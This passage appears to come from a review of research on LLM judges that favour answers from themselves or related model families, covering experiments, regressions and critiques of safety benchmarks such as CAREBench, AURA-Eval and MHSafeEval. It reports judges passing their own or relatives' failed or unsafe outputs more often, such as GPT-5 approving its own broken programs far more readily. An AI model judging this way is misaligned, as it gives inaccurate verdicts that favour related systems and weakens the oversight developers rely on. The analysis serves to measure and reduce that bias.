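Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the judges with human annotators. Three annotators with graduate training in language processing labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator, whose labels barely agreed with the others' and who had left no notes. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a modest kappa of 0.482. On those pairs, the panel of judges matched the human label 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common label.

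The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much a family connection raised an answer's chance of winning. Adding the human labels as a measure of quality barely changed the estimate, which rose from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale. They take this as evidence that differences in quality do not explain the effect.

The test is weaker than it appears, partly because the annotators often disagreed and partly because of its design. All four judges graded every pair, so a quarter of the verdicts on any answer came from its own family's judge, whether the answer was good or bad. Adjusting for a measure of quality that is the same for all four judges therefore changes the estimate very little, and this would probably be true even with perfect human labels. A more informative test would take the pairs on which a related judge disagreed with the unrelated ones and count how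 often people sided with each, but Awuni and colleagues do not report that count.

The judges were also unstable. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. Random slips cannot explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that follows a steady preference with probability $p$ each time gives two different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would produce about the same rate as Gemma.

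Position bias of this kind can hide a family effect but does not create one, because a flipped verdict counts as a tie. Among the pairs on which a judge picked the same winner both times, the family effect was 21.1 points. That figure leaves out the pairs that judges found hard to separate and gives the steadier Qwen judge more weight than the Gemma judge, so it isn't a better estimate of the true effect. Stronger judges may be more consistent. In the news summary experiment, GPT-4 changed its preference with the order in 25% of cases, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

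### How firm the estimate is

Awuni and colleagues repeated their analysis of the family effect in 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The effect was positive every time but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge cut the main estimate from 6.7 points to 3.7, while removing any other judge raised it slightly.

The judges in the main experiment were compressed versions of the larger model in each family. A second run used the smaller models, uncompressed, and produced almost the same estimate, 6.6 points. Both runs used the same answers, though, and the paper does not explain how both sets of judges could have avoided grading their own text. If the smaller models wrote the answers, the second run measured self-preference instead of family preference.

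Four families are also a small sample. When the researchers shuffled the data prompt by prompt, the probability that chance would produce such an effect was 0.0002. When they shuffled the family labels instead, it was 0.038. There are only 24 ways to match four judges with four families, so this second test could hardly have given a much lower probability. The experiment is good evidence about these models on prompts of this kind, but weaker evidence about families in general.

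An effect of this size could still change a ranking. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten was 1.09 points in May 2026. Awuni and colleagues caution that their measure differs from AlpacaEval's, so this gives only a sense of scale. They also found that a panel with one judge related to a candidate changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with the balanced panel of four. Some of those changes would have happened with any change of judges.

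### The likelihood gap

An answer's quality, as people see it, doesn't depend on which model is judging, but its predictability varies from judge to judge. Awuni and colleagues had each judge compute the probability of the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, corresponding to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Answers were therefore much more predictable to judges from the same family.

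They then added the difference in log-probability between the two answers to the regression. The coefficient for a family connection fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A related judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before the adjustment and about 12% after it. The smaller effect was still statistically significant, and more predictable answers also did better when family connection was held constant.

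Awuni and colleagues do not conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because adding a variable to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even if that variable does not mediate the effect. Something else, such as a shared style of training, could make text from a related model both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Predictability may also reflect qualities that the judge has good reason to value, such as clear organisation. To test the cause directly, researchers would have to vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality the same.

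The association matters in practice even if its cause is unknown. Suppose a developer detoxifies a model, finds that the outputs have low perplexity under a related model, and then has a related judge approve them. The two results are probably not separate confirmations, because the judge is likely to favour some outputs for the same reason that their perplexity is low.

### Preferences that perplexity does not explain

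*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied newer judges and compared outputs with similar perplexities. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. The researchers measured how often each judge wrongly passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from models in unrelated families. A ratio of 1 means the judge was equally lenient with both.

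The perplexity comparison covered the nine judges whose internal probabilities were available. Among the quarter of answers each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems, so judges were still about 50% more likely to excuse their own failures. The ratio was only 1.03 on medical conversations. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison.

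The programming results differed more clearly by whether the judge recognised its own answers. The ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it failed to identify. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' account, though answers that a judge can recognise may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Experiments with author labels also suggest that familiarity is not the only cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that familiarity cannot explain why a judge scores the same text differently when told who wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar effect on one of their two collections of news articles, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the names were swapped. These experiments show that judges can respond to author labels, but they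 give little evidence of how often this matters in ordinary evaluations, which usually hide the author.

The language of an answer also affects judges' choices. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges tended to favour the English answer, whether or not it was correct. The researchers wanted to know whether the judges were only favouring predictable text, since models have seen far more English than, say, Yoruba.

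Perplexity explained part of the preference. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of its preference was around −0.3 to −0.4 on English and Chinese answers. Squaring those figures suggests that perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Zhou and colleagues then compared a regression on perplexity alone with one that also included the answer's language. Adding the language improved the predictions, most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

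The study probably understates the role of perplexity. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style so that differences in phrasing would not distort the measurement, but they could not check all the rewrites by hand. Errors in the measured perplexity would weaken its correlation with preference and make language look more important. Language bias also differs from family bias. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that correcting a judge's scores for perplexity makes them fair.

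### Using human scores as the baseline

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate bias from quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, including their own. Three trained people also rated every answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. The researchers modelled each judge's score as

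$$\tilde S=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}]+\lambda_F\,[\text{relative's answer}]+\eta_d+\epsilon$$

$S$ is the average human rating, $\delta_j$ adjusts for how strict or lenient the judge is, $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for the quality being graded. Each bracketed term equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. The two coefficients of interest are $\gamma_j$, the bonus a judge gives its own answers, and $\lambda_F$, the bonus judges in a family give to answers from other models in that family.

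GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also gave inflated scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The inflation was small, but the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-preference.

Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly than the human ratings warranted, mostly because of its grades for faithfulness, which measure whether an answer sticks to the information provided. People saw little difference in faithfulness between the models, but the Llama judges gave low grades, especially to their own answers. So a judge that shares a model's weaknesses is not necessarily lenient about them.

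These estimates depend on the human ratings being accurate. The raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because most answers got high marks, which lowers alpha even when raters usually agree, and all three raters gave the same mark 81% of the time. But noisy ratings understate real differences in quality between models, and the rest of the difference can then show up as bias in the regression. This would make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak ones against themselves, which is roughly what the study found. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise could inflate their estimates. They reached similar conclusions when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a family they had left out of the comparison, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

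Llama judges have shown relatively weak favouritism in other experiments too. Llama had the smallest family effect in the four-family experiment, at 3.4 points. Pombal and colleagues found that, on medical conversations, two Llama 4 judges were less likely to excuse failures in their own answers than in unrelated models' answers, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. On programming problems, the same judges were more likely to excuse their own failures, with ratios of 1.34 and 1.17. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract the same amount on another.

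### A taste that families share

Replacing a related judge with one from another family should remove family preference, but not any preference that all the families share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed data from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues. In that study, five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and the same five then chose between each description and one written by a person.

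Models did not clearly favour their own descriptions over those of other models. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same developer, showed no extra preference for each other, though a single pair is weak evidence. But all five models favoured text written by models, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The numbers come from the original study's public data.

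The four-family experiment could not have detected this shared preference for model-written text, because models wrote all the answers and any such preference cancelled out. In the product comparisons, the shared preference was far larger than any extra preference models had for their own text. A panel of these five models, from four developers, would have agreed with one another about GPT-4's descriptions but disagreed with most people. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may have different preferences.

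### General quality and safety

The judges in these experiments graded general quality, not safety. Awuni and colleagues used everyday requests from chatbot benchmarks, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out prompts that might invite harmful answers. In an appendix, Spiliopoulou and colleagues reanalysed an older dataset in which harmlessness was one of five criteria. GPT-4 and an early Claude model favoured their own answers too, but the estimates combine all five criteria, so they do not show whether either model was lenient about harm in its own answers.

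In medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals, where a wrong verdict could approve an answer that fails to send someone to hospital. However, they checked verdicts against the majority vote of five language models, not against doctors' judgment.

A judge's preference for predictable text could make its safety verdicts either more lenient or stricter. If a modified model gives dangerous advice in its family's usual calm and orderly style, a judge from the same family may assign the answer a high probability and pass it. But if safety training has made dangerous answers improbable for the judge, the same preference would make it stricter. Ratings of helpfulness or completeness cannot show which effect is larger.

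## Experiments that separate favouritism from inability to judge

When a judge approves a wrong answer from its own model, it may favour the answer because of its source, or it may be unable to detect the error. Comparing several judges on the same answers, as the four-family experiment did, cannot separate these explanations, because a judge that shares the writer's misconception will also rate the answer higher than outside judges do. The human labels in that experiment did not establish which judges were right.

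In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models from four developers answer 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own almost three places higher. Telling the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol may be favouring its own answers, missing its own mistakes or recognising merits that the other models miss. Doctors' reviews could show which, but Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting them.

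### Comparing a judge with a gold label

Questions with known answers let researchers check whether a model's preference for its own answers is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were better. Judges still preferred their own wrong answers in some cases, mainly on questions they handled badly themselves.

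Open-ended requests have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, substituted a *gold label*, the combined verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their measure of bias is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that the gold label awards to them:

$$\mathrm{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\right]$$

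Here $\delta$ is how much better the judge's own answer really is, $b$ is the judge's bias, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning.

Comparing the judgments with gold labels can change the conclusion about favouritism. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself against Llama 3.1 70B, giving itself 52.3% of wins when it had 54.5% by the gold label. Without the gold label, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because the Llama model, acting as judge, gave it 50.0%.

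Chen and colleagues compared the gold label with human verdicts on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model won 66% of pairs by the gold label and 63% by the human verdicts, but the label and the verdicts agreed on only 74% of individual pairs.

A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't account for judges that can't tell good answers from bad. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 10% of comparisons, but the model picks winners at random. It will choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 40 points of bias without favouring them. Chen and colleagues found a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that they compared with Llama 3.1 70B, and only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. They concluded that larger models are less biased, but the difference could also arise because larger models are better judges.

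### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, turned this objection into an experiment. They start with a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with one from a third model that also did worse than the rival. The question and the rival's answer stay the same, so the comparison should be about as hard as before, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favour. The remaining favouritism is the difference between the two votes:

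$$D=P(\text{own}\succ\text{rival})-P(\text{stand-in}\succ\text{rival})$$

The first term is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the rival's, and the second is the probability that it votes for the stand-in's answer over the rival's. The researchers ask each question in both orders and average the results. They also average over stand-ins when several qualify.

They reran four earlier studies this way: the two just described, the news summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, and experiments by Mahbub and Feng on disguising who wrote an answer. In all, they tested 16 models on nine datasets with 37,448 comparisons.

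For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect vanished. On the data that Chen and colleagues had released, the model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for the stand-ins' 50.0% of the time, both about chance. For larger Qwen models on the same task, the difference was 9.2 points at 14 billion parameters and 11.9 points at 32 billion, so the control reversed the earlier conclusion about size. The measures are not identical, because Roytburg and colleagues count only the questions on which the judge's answer was worse, but those are the questions that matter for a check meant to catch bad outputs.

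On these hard questions, a judge whose votes were close to 50–50 when its own answer was present also tended to be close to 50–50 when a stand-in replaced that answer, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. We would expect this if the difficulty of the questions caused most of the judges' uncertainty.

### What the 89.6% figure means

The best-known number in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, appears with three different meanings. In the introduction, Roytburg and colleagues write that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. In the abstract, they write that 51% of examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". Read literally, this means that those remaining examples contain most of the self-preference, which is nearly the opposite of the introduction's claim. In the conference's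 lay summary, 89.6% is the share of reported instances that lack the signs of true self-preference.

The published results support the wording in the introduction. The control reduced the effect by an average of 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and task outside the news summary experiment. Including the four news summary results would raise the average to about 93.5%.

The abstract's 51% also needs correcting because it refers to combinations of judge and task, not individual examples. In a count of the published results, 28 of 54 combinations remain significant, close to the introduction's statement that half lose significance. The introduction also gives 44% as the share with no bias or negative bias, but the same results give 21 of 54, or 39%.

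Even with the right wording, 89.6% is easy to misread, because every vote for the judge's own inferior answer counts as measured self-preference. Suppose a judge votes for its own inferior answers 40% of the time and for the stand-ins' 36% of the time. The control reduces the measured effect from 40 points to 4, or by 90%, but the judge is still about 11% more likely to choose a bad answer if it wrote it. Much of what the control removes is a weak judge's ordinary error rate, and those errors still affect a developer who relies on that judge.

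### Where the effect survives

Studies on both sides of the dispute include Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. In the table below, each value in the stand-in column is the vote for the judge's own answer minus the reported difference.

| Task | Source of the correct verdict | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for stand-in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | Language models | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
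| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Language models | 28.9% | 16.6% | 12.3 |
| Translation from German | Language models | 23.3% | 15.2% | 8.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Answer key | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Answer key | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | Running the code | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0.0 |

On AlpacaEval, Gemma was more than twice as likely to vote for an inferior answer when the answer was its own. On mathematics, it voted for wrong answers about 41% of the time whether they were its own or another model's, so those errors are not evidence of favouritism.

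For this judge, the effect survived only where language models had decided which answer was better. Open-ended tasks may leave more room for a judge's taste in style. The labels could also be responsible. If Gemma's answers to open-ended requests were generally better than the stand-ins', its losses would more often be narrow or mislabelled, and even a fair judge would vote for its losing answers more often than for theirs. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that two losing answers are not necessarily equal in quality. They found that judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates overall, which makes a large mismatch less likely but does not rule it out for a particular judge. They recommend using human labels in future work.

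The news summary results are especially hard to interpret. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for losing summaries by the stand-ins. But the stand-ins for GPT-4 included newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. Also, the model that decided which summaries lost was GPT-5, a later model from the same developer as both judges.

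Language-model labels cannot explain the surviving effects on MMLU, which has an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B was 19.3 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for the stand-ins', and Llama 3.3 70B was 23.3 points more likely. Both differences are statistically significant, although the estimates use only 50 and 58 wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the tests on mathematics, programming and MMLU using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. This is a stricter test of favouritism, because a judge that believes the wrong answer should accept it from anyone. Averaged over the three tasks, Llama 3.3 70B still gave its own version 13.5 points more support, Qwen2.5-32B gave 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B gave 7.9. Most of the smaller models gave their own versions no extra support. Some larger judges therefore seem to be swayed by their own way of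 arguing for an answer, as well as by any mistaken belief in the answer.

### Failures that a program can verify

The study of rubric grading by Pombal and colleagues provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Two of its three benchmarks get the correct verdict from a program rather than from a human or a model. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and running the code shows which tests it fails. The study again measures how often a judge passes an output that has failed.

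On the programming problems, 11 of the 12 judges passed failures from other models in their own family significantly more often than failures from unrelated models. GPT-5 passed its family's failures at about 12 times the rate for unrelated models. On IFEval, all 12 judges passed their own family's failures more often, but most of the differences were small and could have been due to chance.

The judges' treatment of their own programs varied even more.

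| Judge | Own failed tests passed | Unrelated models' failed tests passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |

Difficulty alone does not explain why GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, an openly available model from the same developer, are lenient towards their own programs. GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its rare mistakes may be subtle enough that any judge would struggle with them. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in four of the five groups that contained its failures. In the fifth, where programs were easiest to judge, it passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was above 1 in every group but the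 easiest, though it varied widely, from 1.1 to 8.4.

They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as to pass Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as to pass Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison used between 200 and 250 tests, so the ratios are uncertain, but both 95% intervals were entirely above 3.

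These controls make general inability an unlikely explanation for GPT-5's result. They do not establish favouritism, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 may have misread the problem in the same way when writing its program and when judging it, while Claude's program had a different bug that GPT-5 could easily see. There may also be a selection effect, because a model that checks its work before answering fixes the mistakes it notices and leaves the ones it is bad at noticing.

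A judge has a *shared inability* when it is weak on exactly the errors that the generator makes. This differs from favouritism because the judge would make the same mistake if another model had written the identical program. It also differs from the general uncertainty of a judge that finds every answer to a question hard to assess. In Jin and colleagues' tests on medical images, models accepted their own errors far more readily than other models' errors. Shared inability explains this result as well as favouritism does. Pairing programs that contain the same bug, as Roytburg and colleagues paired identical wrong answers, would help separate the two explanations.

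The two studies disagree less than their headline results make it seem. A 90% reduction in Roytburg and colleagues' experiment corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1 on Pombal and colleagues' scale. On IFEval, the judges' ratios for their own outputs ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. Both studies therefore found little extra leniency in most judges and substantial extra leniency in some of the more capable ones. The extreme results come from GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, which Roytburg and colleagues did not test as judges.

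### What this means for approving a model's outputs

A bias ratio is a poor guide to choosing a judge for safety checks. By this measure, Gemma 3 12B is the least biased judge in the table and GPT-5 is by far the most biased. But Gemma approved about 60% of its own broken programs and GPT-5 approved 38% of its own, so a developer who chose the least biased judge would have approved a larger share of broken programs. The difference in judging ability is probably larger than these figures suggest, since GPT-5's failures tend to be harder to spot.

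The distinction between favouritism and inability matters most when a judge ranks competing models. General uncertainty affects the scores of all the models, so it makes the ranking less reliable without necessarily favouring those related to the judge. When the judge decides whether to approve a single modified model, inability can be as harmful as favouritism. If the judge passes 80 of that model's 100 dangerous outputs, those 80 get through in either case.

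The right remedy depends on whether a judge favours outputs from its own model family or can't recognise bad outputs. A developer can investigate this by giving the judge bad outputs from unrelated models. Suppose the judge passes 80 of 100 bad outputs from its own family. If it also passes 80 of 100 comparable outputs from unrelated models, favouritism is an unlikely cause, and an outside judge with the same gaps in its knowledge will do no better. If it passes only 20 of them, the problem is specific to its own family's outputs, and an equally capable judge from another family should help. This test requires outputs that people or programs have already shown to be bad, and the two sets must be similar enough for a fair comparison.

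Some remedies aim mainly at favouritism. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut the measured bias of one Llama 3.1 8B model from 18.7 points to 7.2. Rewriting could hide a familiar style from the judge, but a rewrite that preserved the meaning would keep any false claims. Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of judges from five families, which reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4. However, the five judges shared some errors. On tests that every model had failed, they agreed more often than expected by chance on which failures to mark as passes.

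Hiding the author's identity removes another source of favouritism. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose sets of story elements from a shared list, then graded one another's choices. They wrote no text, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. The overall effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But describing a set as "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had chosen it. The wording alone of a prompt that asks a model to check "your answer" could therefore make the check more lenient.

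Asking the judge to reason before its verdict might help with either problem, but the evidence is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning removed the excess for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU but raised it from none to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on IFEval, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92% but also raised its ratio from about 1.0 to 1.6. The model improved less on its own failures than on other models'.

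A judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct needs more information or skill. A more capable judge may help, even if it comes from the same family. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model helped detect a smaller one's consistent errors. The judge can also be given a correct answer for comparison. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models given a reference answer could accurately grade answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly, and they showed no significant tendency to favour their own outputs.

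A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with different ones and telling judges to grade by the replacements. Even strong judges often fell back on what they had learned in training. The swapped answers were artificial, but a judge with a misconception faces the same conflict when the reference is correct, which is when a developer most needs it to follow the reference.

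## Tests for lenient judges inside safety benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks can't use a program to check answers, so their builders rely on judges, and the strongest judges come from the same developers as the models being tested. Several teams that published benchmarks in 2026 checked whether their judges were lenient towards related models. They reached different conclusions, partly because some of the checks could have missed a large bias.

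### A regression on child-safety verdicts

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that involve a risk to a child, who may be the user or someone the user could harm. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score each response from 1 (safe) to 5, and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counts as a failure. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4.

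The researchers first compared the failure rates that each judge gave each model and saw no strong sign of favouritism. That comparison can miss leniency towards a weak model, as it did with the Yi judge in the four-family experiment, and GPT-5.4 had the most failures here. The researchers then fitted a regression to individual verdicts, which separates leniency from quality:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{unacceptable})}{\Pr(\text{acceptable})}=\alpha+\beta\,[\text{same family}]+r_m+s_j$$

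Here $r_m$ adjusts for how often judges flag model $m$, $s_j$ adjusts for how strict judge $j$ is, and the bracket equals 1 when the judge and the responding model belong to the same family. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at −0.350 from 7,489 verdicts, so the odds that a judge flagged a response were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own family. The size of the effect in percentage points depends on how often a judge from another family would flag the model's responses.

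| Flagged by an unrelated judge | Flagged by a related judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 49% | 9 points |
| 32% | 25% | 7 points |
| 7% | 5% | 2 points |

The rates in the first column are close to the panel's failure rates for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A related judge would lower the safest model's failure rate by the fewest points but the largest proportion, since it would overlook more than a quarter of the responses that an unrelated judge would flag. The researchers call the leniency modest and find that it barely affects how the models compare. That is reasonable when failure rates are as far apart as 7% and 58%.

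Judging by the reported p-value, a bias half as large would probably have been statistically significant in the regression. Two of the responding models, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2, do not share a family with any judge, which helps establish how strict each judge normally is. But the regression uses one coefficient for all three families, so it could mask one very lenient judge if the other two are fair.

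The regression also covers only five responding models, and in every same-family pair a model is judging its own responses. It leaves out Claude Fable 5, so it cannot show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was lenient towards that newer Claude model, which ranked first. It also cannot distinguish favouritism from a shared inability to detect the problem.

### Replacing the related judge

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested *agents*, which are models that act through tools such as email and file systems. It cut off records of agents' work at a risky moment and had each tested model write the next step. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then voted on whether that step was safe, using a written explanation of the risk.

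Four of the 20 tested models shared a developer with one of the judges. For each of these four, the researchers took 250 samples, replaced the related judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and counted the votes again.

| Model under test | Safe, original panel | Safe, related judge replaced | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 76.4% | 0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 4.8) |
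| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 79.6% | 0.4 (−0.9 to 1.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 69.6% | 0.8 (−1.3 to 2.9) |

Every interval includes zero, and Shang and colleagues conclude that they found no statistically detectable bias. But all four differences are in the direction of leniency, with an average of 0.9 points. If the four estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that average runs from about −0.1 to 1.9, so a small bias is still plausible. A bias of that size could not explain the benchmark's main finding, a gap of 12.9 points between the closest models in the frontier and open-weight groups, but it could affect the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only 0.4 points apart under the original panel.

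The widths of the intervals suggest that the test would usually have detected a shift of about 2 points for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only one of about 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. These are shifts in the panel's verdict, and the bias of a single judge could be much larger. Replacing one of three judges changes the majority only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the samples, and on those samples the related judge votes "safe" at a rate $u$ and its replacement at a rate $v$, then

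$$\text{shift}=d\,(u-v)$$

If the other two judges disagree on one sample in five, a shift of 2 percentage points means that the related judge voted "safe" 10 percentage points more often than its replacement on the disputed samples. The test shows whether the published score would change, but it provides little evidence about how biased a judge would be on its own.

The replacement judge may also be stricter or more lenient than the original towards every model. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro were generally more lenient than Claude Opus 4.6, that difference could cancel out Opus's leniency towards itself and leave no shift. To correct for this, researchers could make the same replacement when judging models with no relative on the panel, such as GLM-5.1, and subtract the resulting shift.

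Replacing one judge model with another cannot reveal an error that both make. Suppose a model takes 100 dangerous actions and the original judge passes 30 of them. If the new judge passes the same 30, the score stays the same and the original judge appears accurate. Judges from different developers share some errors, so finding those errors requires labels from a source other than these models.

Shang and colleagues compared the majority verdict of a larger panel of five judges with human labels on 84 actions. The two matched 66 times, or 78.6%. The sample included many cases on which the judges had disagreed, so the benchmark's overall error rate is probably lower. When all five judges agreed, they matched the human label in 37 of 38 cases, which suggests that unanimous errors were rare on this task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not one of the five, so its accuracy is unknown.

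### Agreement between two judges

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models responded as counsellors to a client played by another model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the harm in each reply. To check for favouritism, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite grade the replies too, and measured how often the two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful.

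Agreement was 60.3% for replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 61.9% for those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other six models, it ranged from 40.6% to 57.1%. Lee and colleagues argue that self-preference would have made agreement unusually high for OpenAI's model, and they take the absence of that pattern as evidence against self-preference.

The rate of agreement can't support this conclusion, because it doesn't show which judge was more lenient. Suppose the first judge flags a share $a$ of a model's replies, the second flags a share $b$, and their verdicts are unrelated. They will agree on a share

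$$A=ab+(1-a)(1-b)=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right)$$

A judge's bias in favour of related models can raise its agreement with a second judge, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the first judge flags 80% of other models' harmful replies but only 40% of a related model's. If the second judge flags 30% of the replies from each group, agreement is 38% for the other models and 54% for the related one. If the second judge flags 70%, agreement falls from 62% to 46%. If it flags half, agreement is 50% for both groups, whatever share the first judge flags.

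Agreement close to 50% suggests that the verdicts may have been nearly unrelated, and this test is least informative in that case. Safety judges can agree much more often. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), GPT and Llama judges agreed on 75% of labels for one set of safety tests and 81% for another, but they still disagreed enough to disrupt rankings.

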